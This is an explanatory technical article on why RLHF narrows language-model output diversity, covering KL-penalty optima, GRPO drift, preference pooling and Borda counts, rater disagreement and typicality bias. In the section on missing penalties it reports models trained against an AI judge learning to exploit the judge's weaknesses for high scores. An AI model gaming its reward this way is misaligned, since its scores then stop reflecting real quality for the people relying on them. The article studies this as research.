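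GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so by their definition a rare correct answer that stays rare is part of the collapse. But training has not made that answer less likely relative to other correct answers, and the imbalance was already in the reference model. Reward gaps, by contrast, remove variety that the reference model had. A reward model that returns continuous scores is also unlikely to rate two responses exactly equally, and at β = 0.001 a gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000.

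A weak penalty can favor a rare response that has a higher reward than the common ones. In one example, a response with a reference probability of about 1.7% has a reward of 0.75, and one with a probability of about 0.26% has a reward of 1.0. The optimal policy gives them equal probability when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.13. The more common response is more likely at larger values of β, and the rarer one at smaller values.

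### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes's rule. The reference model is the prior, which is what to expect before seeing any evidence. The term $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence that a response is good, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, which is the prior updated with that evidence.

We can produce the same distribution by drawing responses from the reference model and rejecting some of them. We always keep A or B, but we keep C or D only with probability $e^{-0.1/\beta}$ and otherwise draw again. This keeps 37% of the draws of C and D at β = 0.1 and one in 22,000 at β = 0.01.

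Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns reward maximisation into an update of an existing distribution, which is why RLHF can preserve the fluency and diversity of the original model. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. An update can also leave most of a distribution's proportions unchanged. If the evidence only rules out responses that contain curses, all other responses keep their original proportions relative to one another.

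But Bayes's rule allows evidence of any strength. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward counts as near-conclusive evidence, so the posterior can be very narrow. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing settings like β. Their mathematics agrees with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, so whether the penalty preserves diversity depends on how large the reward gaps are relative to β.

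*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a lemma that if the reference model gives every action nonzero probability, the penalised optimum does too. The lemma is correct, because an exponential is never zero, and the paper describes this result as avoiding mode collapse. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise calls the penalty a prerequisite for an optimum that isn't degenerate.

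However, an output can have non-zero probability and still almost never appear. In ten samples, the reference model has a 65% chance of producing D at least once. The optimum has a 37% chance at β = 0.1 and a 0.006% chance at β = 0.01. Even in a thousand samples at β = 0.01, the chance is 0.65%. At β = 0.001, D's probability is about $5\times10^{-45}$, too small for it to appear in practice.

### Forward and reverse KL

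A common rule in machine learning is that minimising reverse KL "seeks modes" and minimising forward KL "covers" them, where a mode is a peak of the target distribution. The rule comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, the reverse form, puts the curve on one peak, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, the forward form, spreads it across both. People who apply the rule to RLHF blame its reverse KL penalty for lost variety and propose using forward KL instead.

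GX-Chen and colleagues reject this reasoning. A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, and if it can match a two-peaked target exactly, that match brings both divergences to zero. The target, $\pi^*$, also differs from the reference model. As the derivation shows, maximising the penalised objective means minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$, so a model that reaches the optimum has as many peaks as $\pi^*$. The rewards, the reference model and β determine that number.

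Using the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ as the penalty produces a different optimum:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that the reference model can already produce a response with the highest reward. Responses with equal rewards still have the same probability ratio as in the reference model, so a forward penalty doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

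Forward KL looks gentler on lower-scoring responses at the same β, but the same β does not represent the same strength in the two formulas. For the four responses at β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves C with 1.9% and D with 0.9%, more than a thousand times as much as the reverse penalty does. Both penalties keep A and B at 4 to 3 and C and D at 2 to 1, and differ only in how much probability goes to each pair. In this example, each penalty can therefore produce any distribution the other produces, using a different β. With three or more reward levels, the two penalties no longer give the same range of distributions, and the forward penalty lowers the probability of low-scoring responses more gradually as β shrinks.

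The ICLR version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that the type of penalty affects the shape of the target distribution. But with weak regularisation or equal verifiable rewards, both types tend to concentrate the distribution on a single high-reward region.

Many systems may already use something closer to forward KL than their descriptions suggest. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, compares each response with others to the same prompt. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual implementation of GRPO's KL penalty minimises a forward KL at each token instead of following the gradient of the intended reverse KL.

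### What training adds

Developers don't compute $\pi^*$ directly because nobody can list every response a language model might give. They train the model on sampled responses instead, and whether this reaches the optimum is an empirical question.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on a prompt asking for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one run. That answer was usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training.

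The formula for the optimum does not predict that result by itself, because the two numbers have equal rewards and so should have kept their original ratio. The number that started out less likely also cannot become the more likely one at the optimum, yet this apparently happened in a few runs. The researchers did find the predicted behaviour in a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, where two equally rewarded answers whose reference probabilities differed by a factor of 15 still differed by that factor after training. Something in the language model's training evidently pushed it further than the objective required.

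Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They analyse training without a penalty, in a simplified setting where each outcome has its own adjustable parameter. Let $p_i$ be an outcome's probability and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

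The probabilities appear on the right side of the equation because the model samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. In the four-response example, A and B both start with an advantage of 0.03, but A's term is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 and B's is 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, so A pulls ahead. By the time C and D together have fallen to 0.7%, A is at 83% and B is at 16%. The penalised optimum would have kept A at 57% and B at 43%.

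The equation above comes from the paper's theorem and its proof. The abstract instead describes a ratio that changes in proportion to the difference in reward, which would stay fixed when the rewards are equal. The drift comes from how this form of gradient ascent moves through the possible distributions. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the goal of maximising expected reward, but every split between A and B has the same expected reward. An update that changed each log-probability in proportion to its advantage alone would keep the ratio of A to B at 4 to 3.

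The theorem also doesn't cover training with a KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues argue that such penalties only counteract the pressure towards collapse. The optimum with the penalty still has A and B at 4 to 3, so the penalty pulls A back once it exceeds its share, but only weakly when β is small.

In one experiment, an agent moves through a grid towards either of two goals with equal rewards. There are 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. With GRPO, the agent reached both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the goal with 35 paths in nearly every run, even with a bonus for randomness.

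Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with several valid answers that can be listed in full. Samples from the model trained with GRPO and a KL penalty recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 10% of the valid logical expressions. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%, so the model was able to produce many of the missing answers. But this change alters the training objective as well as the method of optimizing it, and the paper gives no recovery rates for the model before training, so the experiment can't show how much variety GRPO removed.

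Random sampling can cause collapse too. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early luck affects every later draw. Even if two correct answers are equally likely, a group of eight samples contains four of each only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one answer gets more reinforcement than the other.

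*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes a similar drift using a model from population genetics, in which one variant of a gene can take over a small population by chance. Noise from small batches moves the model being trained among equally correct solutions until it settles on one or a few. According to the analysis, DPO would tend to make correct solutions equally likely without noise, but with noise a subset can dominate under DPO too. This kind of drift could explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 experiment apparently settled on the less likely number.

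An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, made a related argument about PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. In its example, the word "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. PPO compares each word's reward with a running estimate, and each draw of "party" lowers that estimate, so the next "wedding" again earns more than expected. After two draws of each word, the probability of "wedding" has risen from 50% to 88%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Commenters blamed the learning rate or too little exploration, and argued that a system should strongly prefer the better option once it knows which one that is. The post's main author later added that evidence had persuaded him that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had thought.

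### Weak, faulty and missing penalties

The Olmo 3 team dropped the KL penalty, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes that other recent methods for verifiable rewards also omit it so that the model can move further from its starting point. The paper cites work suggesting that a carefully designed penalty can improve both reasoning and stability.

The practice extends to tasks where no program can check the answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against the scores of an AI judge, with a penalty weight of zero by default. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge, earning high scores from it but not from a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B showed similar exploitation at every weight tested from 0.001 to 0.1. This weakens one argument for the penalty, that it limits such exploitation, but the test measured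 reward, not the variety of outputs.

Even when a developer includes a penalty, the code may not apply it properly. Shah and colleagues examined four ways of programming it and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so it contributes only noise, whatever the value of β. Readers therefore can't always use a published β directly in the formula for $\pi^*$.

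Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems. In the two versions that trained stably, a smaller β led to higher accuracy, which gives developers a reason to weaken the penalty. The penalty did help keep training stable when the model that generated the responses lagged several updates behind the one in training. They did not measure variety either.

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the objective doesn't include that model, which affects the result only as the starting point for training. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that always gives the same correct answer is optimal, and so is one that gives every correct answer equally often. Which of these the trained model ends up closer to depends on the starting probabilities, the update rule, chance and when the developers stop training.

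## What is lost when many people's preferences are averaged into one score?

The rewards in the formulas above come from human judgements, and people disagree. RLHF pools everyone's judgements into one score per response, then tunes the model to produce responses with high scores. These two steps discard different information.

### Two answers and a 60:40 split

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, which gives a Bradley-Terry score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With only two answers, the 60/40 split can be recovered from the gap, but who chose which answer and how much they cared cannot. The gap is 0.41 whether 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or every rater chooses A six times out of ten.

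The proportions change in the second step. Putting the gap into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The votes multiply the reference ratio by 1.5 at β = 1, and by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, at β = 0.1.

| Share of A in the reference model | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
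|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

Only one cell of the table reproduces the 60:40 split. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat the mismatch as a bias in the algorithm. They call its extreme form "preference collapse", in which the tuned model almost ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer, and without a penalty the tuned model always gives that answer. With a penalty and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 88% of the time at InstructGPT's β of 0.02.

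They also claim that this happens even with a perfect reward model, and the table bears them out, since the score gap of 0.41 is exactly right in every row. More votes would not help either. Skobelev and colleagues note that such effects persist however much preference data a developer collects. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, likewise warn that standard methods can turn a slight majority in pooled annotations into a strong preference for the majority view. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker hold.)

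Xiao and colleagues are only partly right to blame the KL penalty. The penalty does carry over the reference model's biases, as the rows for 1% and 99% show, and the researchers prove that other divergences of the same general family do too. But the amplification in the right-hand column comes from weakening the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the probabilities the reference model gave them. One response usually took nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this, because each added token lowers a text's probability.

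This is weak evidence that whole viewpoints disappear, because the probability of a minority view is the total across all the ways to express it. A long response may be a million times less probable than a short one, but a million similar long responses could together be as likely as the short one.

It is also debatable whether a model's outputs should match the vote. Xiao and colleagues call for a match only on prompts with no single correct answer. They add that real reward models tend to overfit, and that β can then correct the scale of the scores. If overfitting doubled the gap from 0.41 to 0.81, a β of 2 would bring A back to 60%.

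### Three answers and the Borda count

With three or more answers, pooling itself distorts the vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and everyone prefers B to C.

The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, scores each answer by how many of the others a voter ranks below it, averaged over voters. A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B gets 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4, so B wins although most people put A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, in which three people like blue best but red wins by 7 points to 6.

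Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. If $r_a$ is the score of answer $a$, then for every answer

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is its actual number of wins. If the prediction were too low, raising $r_a$ would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. An answer's average number of wins is its Borda count.

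In the example, the fitted scores are 0 for B, −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C.

| Comparison | Actual votes | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores give each answer the right total but get every individual comparison wrong, including the winner between A and B. Three answers have three separate vote splits but only two independent score gaps, so the scores generally can't reproduce all three splits. Optimisation then amplifies the distorted result. With equal reference probabilities, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises B's share of the outputs from 51% to 95.5%, while A, the majority's first choice, falls from 38% to 4.5%.

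Here A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the RLHF optimum can miss a Condorcet winner, but only when no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the votes exactly. When the scores fit, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest reward.

Sometimes no answer beats every other answer head-to-head. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Borda counts are equal, so the scores are too, and at the optimum the tuned model keeps the reference model's proportions. A small change in the size of the groups would break the tie. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF without a penalty then settles on the single answer with the highest Borda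 count, which can't express a lack of consensus.

### How far the Borda result reaches

The Borda winner is a defensible choice. In the first example, nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as favouring broadly acceptable second choices over what a majority strongly wants. Many people would accept that for a single public decision, but a language model answers each user separately, so a compromise is less necessary.

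The same review lists as a drawback that adding similar options can change the winner. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, but adding C, an answer everyone considers worse than B, makes B win. In preference data, the competing answers usually come from sampling a model, so the kinds of answers the model tends to produce may affect which one wins.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% who favour A claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, the Borda counts would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. Hired contractors have little reason to coordinate their answers, but users who want to promote a cause might do so.

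The theorem assumes idealised conditions, with unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. In real preference data, most responses appear only once or a few times, and the reward model has to infer their scores from similar responses.

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer can also make it contradict a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that without this restriction, the Borda count ranks one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the proof that the restriction breaks this guarantee. The proof uses two answers that differ by a tiny amount and that all voters rank the same way. The best overall fit reverses their order because the weights that suit the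 other answers favour the one that voters rank lower. A neural reward model learns its own features, so the proof shows a possible failure rather than a typical one.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, a 2025 proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. That condition holds for most of InstructGPT's training data. If "majority" means a majority of the collected labels, the condition helps because each vote is 100 to 0, so an answer that wins all its comparisons has the highest possible Borda count. But the collected labels may not match the population's preferences. In the 60:40 case, a single randomly chosen rater prefers B to A four times in ten.

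### How much people care

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would prefer other content, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

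Suppose that 80% of users are from high-income families, and that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each of them by one unit and increases it by 20 units for each of the others. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units per user, but the votes go 80 to 20 against it. If the reference model is equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out, the tuned model would mention it in 20% of its answers at β = 1 and in about one in a million at β = 0.1.

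Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 20, the average benefit would turn negative, but every vote would stay the same. Numerical ratings carry some information about how strong preferences are, although people use scales differently. But giving strong preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

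An experiment with artificial data shows how much pooled scores can undervalue divisive answers. The options were numbers between 0 and 1, and every simulated rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. If an option was 0.8 or higher, half the raters valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value was still its own number. The scores learned from comparisons closely followed the Borda count. That count ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 equal to one that everybody values at 0.4, because half the raters place the first option at the bottom.

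### Groups that want different things

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument against a single reward as an impossibility result. A single reward implies one probability that people prefer response A to response B. If two groups choose A at different rates, that probability must be wrong for at least one of them, and the unavoidable error grows as the groups' preferences diverge.

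For example, if 60% of raters belong to a group that chooses A 90% of the time, and 40% to a group that chooses A 15% of the time, the pooled rate is 54% + 6% = 60%. A reward fitted to that rate understates the larger group's preference for A by 30 percentage points and overstates the smaller group's by 45. No single reward can bring the error below 37.5 points for both groups. Xiao and colleagues contrast this argument with their own, which assumes that the reward represents everyone's preferences correctly and finds fault with the optimisation.

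The impossibility depends on the reward model's input. The model scores a response together with its prompt, so if the prompt reveals the user's group, one reward model can score A high for one group and low for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from this input "hidden context". In the college example, the problem would disappear if the student mentioned a low family income and the training data contained enough such prompts.

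In their experiment with real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues knew the hidden context, which was the criterion raters used. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines two sets of comparisons, one in which raters chose the more helpful response and one in which they chose the less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and a third on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

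| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model did worse than the harmlessness model on jailbreaks and worse than the helpfulness model on helpfulness. This shows that pooling two standards can produce scores that fit each standard less well than a separate model's scores do. However, the conflict was between the raters' instructions, not their values, and the experiment tested reward models without tuning a chatbot on them.

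### Reward models on disputed answers

Most preference datasets have too few judgements per item to reveal how divided people are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per item. They took 50 questions from Infinity-Chat, their set of about 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked chatbots. For each question, 25 people rated each of 15 responses and compared each of 10 pairs of responses, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons in total.

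The researchers then checked how well reward models and AI judges ranked the same material. The table shows rank correlations with the average human preference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The right-hand column leaves out the 175 pairs on which people agreed most.

| Scorer | All 500 pairs | The 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.169 |
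| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.108 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.164 | 0.035 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.239 | 0.032 |

Correlations also fell for the 1-to-5 ratings, and for responses that people considered similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people on average find equally good, and that tuning on those scores makes a model overvalue one of them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute three other results from Jiang and colleagues' paper, about repetition in models' outputs and its remedies, but they don't criticize the ratings.

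Part of the fall in correlation is unavoidable, however. On a disputed pair, the average human preference is close to zero by definition. With 25 raters evenly split, chance alone moves the measured share by about 10 percentage points, so much of the order among disputed pairs is random, and even a perfect reward model would correlate less well with it. A fairer benchmark would be how well a random half of the raters predicts the other half on the same pairs.

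Correlations also don't show how large the score gaps are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the gaps in *Diverging Preferences* by training reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 response pairs with three to five annotators each. One model learned to predict scores on a 1-to-5 scale from the annotators' merged labels. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when the annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 points when most of them called a tie, and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The model therefore scored sharply disputed pairs much more like agreed pairs than like ties.

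Training on every annotator's label separately made the gaps smaller, but the reward models still failed to distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. This is stronger evidence for the concern than the correlations are, because the optimisation step acts on gap size.

### Disagreement as noise or as difference

A good defence of pooling is that a lot of disagreement is error. Suppose A is correct and everyone would prefer it after careful thought, but each rater independently makes a mistake 40% of the time. The votes again split 60 to 40. A model that gives A 98% of the time is then much better than one that reproduces the split, because the minority view it drops is a mistake. A majority of 25 such raters would also pick A 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rater.

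Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this defence. Pooled comparisons rank answers by their average value if each rater's error is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition. But a mistake in a long technical answer is harder to spot than one in a short answer, so errors may differ between answers and favour certain kinds of response. Averaging would then preserve that bias.

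There is evidence that both kinds of disagreement are common. In OpenAI's summarisation study, most of the researchers' disagreement disappeared once they discussed the cases, which suggests that oversights caused more of it than differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for chatbot answers. They examined HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the second of which has 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. Not counting slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

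| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The table omits causes related to refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their method can't fully establish this, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Even when two responses differ in length, an annotator may have disagreed with the others out of carelessness. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another in their classifications.

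Asking the same people twice would be a better test. The table below compares two explanations of a 60:40 split.

| Explanation | Two different raters agree | One rater agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time at random | 52% | 52% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 52% | 100% |

Agreement between raters, the figure most papers report, is the same whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because they choose inconsistently. Only having raters repeat their judgements can distinguish the two, and this works best after a delay long enough for them to forget their first choice. A rater who consistently overlooks the same factual error would still appear to have a stable preference. To rule this out, researchers could point out the error and see whether the rater's choice changes.

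A rater's other choices offer a third kind of evidence about whether disagreement reflects taste or chance. If it reflects taste, someone who preferred short answers on earlier questions should tend to prefer them on new ones, and a model should predict votes better when given the rater's identity. If disagreement is random, that information won't improve the predictions. Researchers can accurately measure the size of a split from twenty-five votes on one item, but they can't explain it unless they also follow individual raters across items.

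Methods that estimate disagreement from the text also don't separate differing standards from rater error. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, and computed how much of the variation in scores the text explains. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the measure detected the mixture of standards. But what they call hidden context includes random error, so careless raters would also lower the share.

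Zhang and colleagues built similar models, which were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed pairs. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable, but so are careless mistakes if some pairs are harder to judge. The researchers also released the individual annotations for both datasets, which had been public only in merged form. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it would have had no examples of strongly divided opinion.

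## Do raters themselves favour typical text?

Pooling enough votes tends to cancel random mistakes, but not a bias that all raters share. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters share a "typicality bias", a liking for familiar wording that tends to lead them to pick the more conventional of two equally good answers. If the proposal is right, preference data would narrow a model's outputs even if all raters had the same tastes, the reward model fitted their votes perfectly and training reached the exact optimum.

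The hypothesis draws on several findings from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic, by which things that come to mind easily seem more likely, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings make the bias plausible, but they can't show how strong it is in people paid to judge chatbot answers against written guidelines.

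### From a shared bias to a narrower model

To put a number on typicality, the researchers use the log-probability that a base model gives a response. They then write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses. If α is 0, typicality has no effect. If α is 1 and one of two equally good answers is twice as probable as the other, raters choose the more probable one two times out of three.

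The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With this reward, the bias term contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so their probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Without the bias, the exponent is 1, so these answers keep their original proportions.

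Suppose three equally good answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the reference model, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new shares of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of choices falls from 2.6 to 2.0. A larger α or a smaller β raises the exponent, and as the exponent grows, the share of the most typical answer approaches 1.

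### Measuring the bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset in which about 200 contractors in the United States gave 37,120 responses separate ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each response on its own. A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, four per prompt before filtering.

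Zhang, Yu and colleagues used these ratings to form 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They treated the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well typicality predicted the winner. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token under one of two large base models. They also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

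| Pairs | Base model | α | Standard error | Wins by a response one standard deviation more typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 0.07 | 59% |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 60% |
| All, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.05 | 64% |
| All, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 65% |

The win rates in the last column are calculated from the paper's odds ratios and assume that both responses are equally correct, so 50% would mean no effect. All four estimates are far too large to be explained by chance.

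The paper's appendix extends the check to four more datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Skywork Preference. The researchers sampled 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often five smaller base models gave the preferred response a higher likelihood. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred responses may have been more probable because they were better. Larger base models generally showed higher rates, which would also happen if larger models were better at recognising good text. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so that dataset can't show a bias in human raters.

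### Per token or per response

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token. This difference changes the prediction a great deal.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. Putting 0.57 straight into the derivation with β = 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7, and the three answers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

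But a bias of that size on whole responses would make raters reject almost anything long. If each extra token has a surprise of one nat, 50 extra tokens would lower a response's reward by 28 points, and a gap of three points is enough for raters to prefer the higher-scoring response 95% of the time. Real raters don't behave like this, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets.

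If the bias acts on the per-token average instead, the exponent for a response of $T$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta T)$. HelpSteer responses average 497 characters, very roughly 100 tokens. At that length and β = 0.1, the exponent is only 1.06, and the three answers would end up at 51%, 30% and 19%.

The per-token bias can still matter when responses differ in style. One standard deviation in the equal-correctness pairs is about 0.6 nats per token, which corresponds to 0.35 points of reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are plainly worded and the other half are equally good but less typical by that amount. At β = 0.1, the optimum would give the plainly worded half 97% of the output. But two jokes in equally ordinary language would keep nearly the same proportions as before. The measured bias is therefore much better evidence for a shift towards conventional writing than for collapse onto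 one conventional answer.

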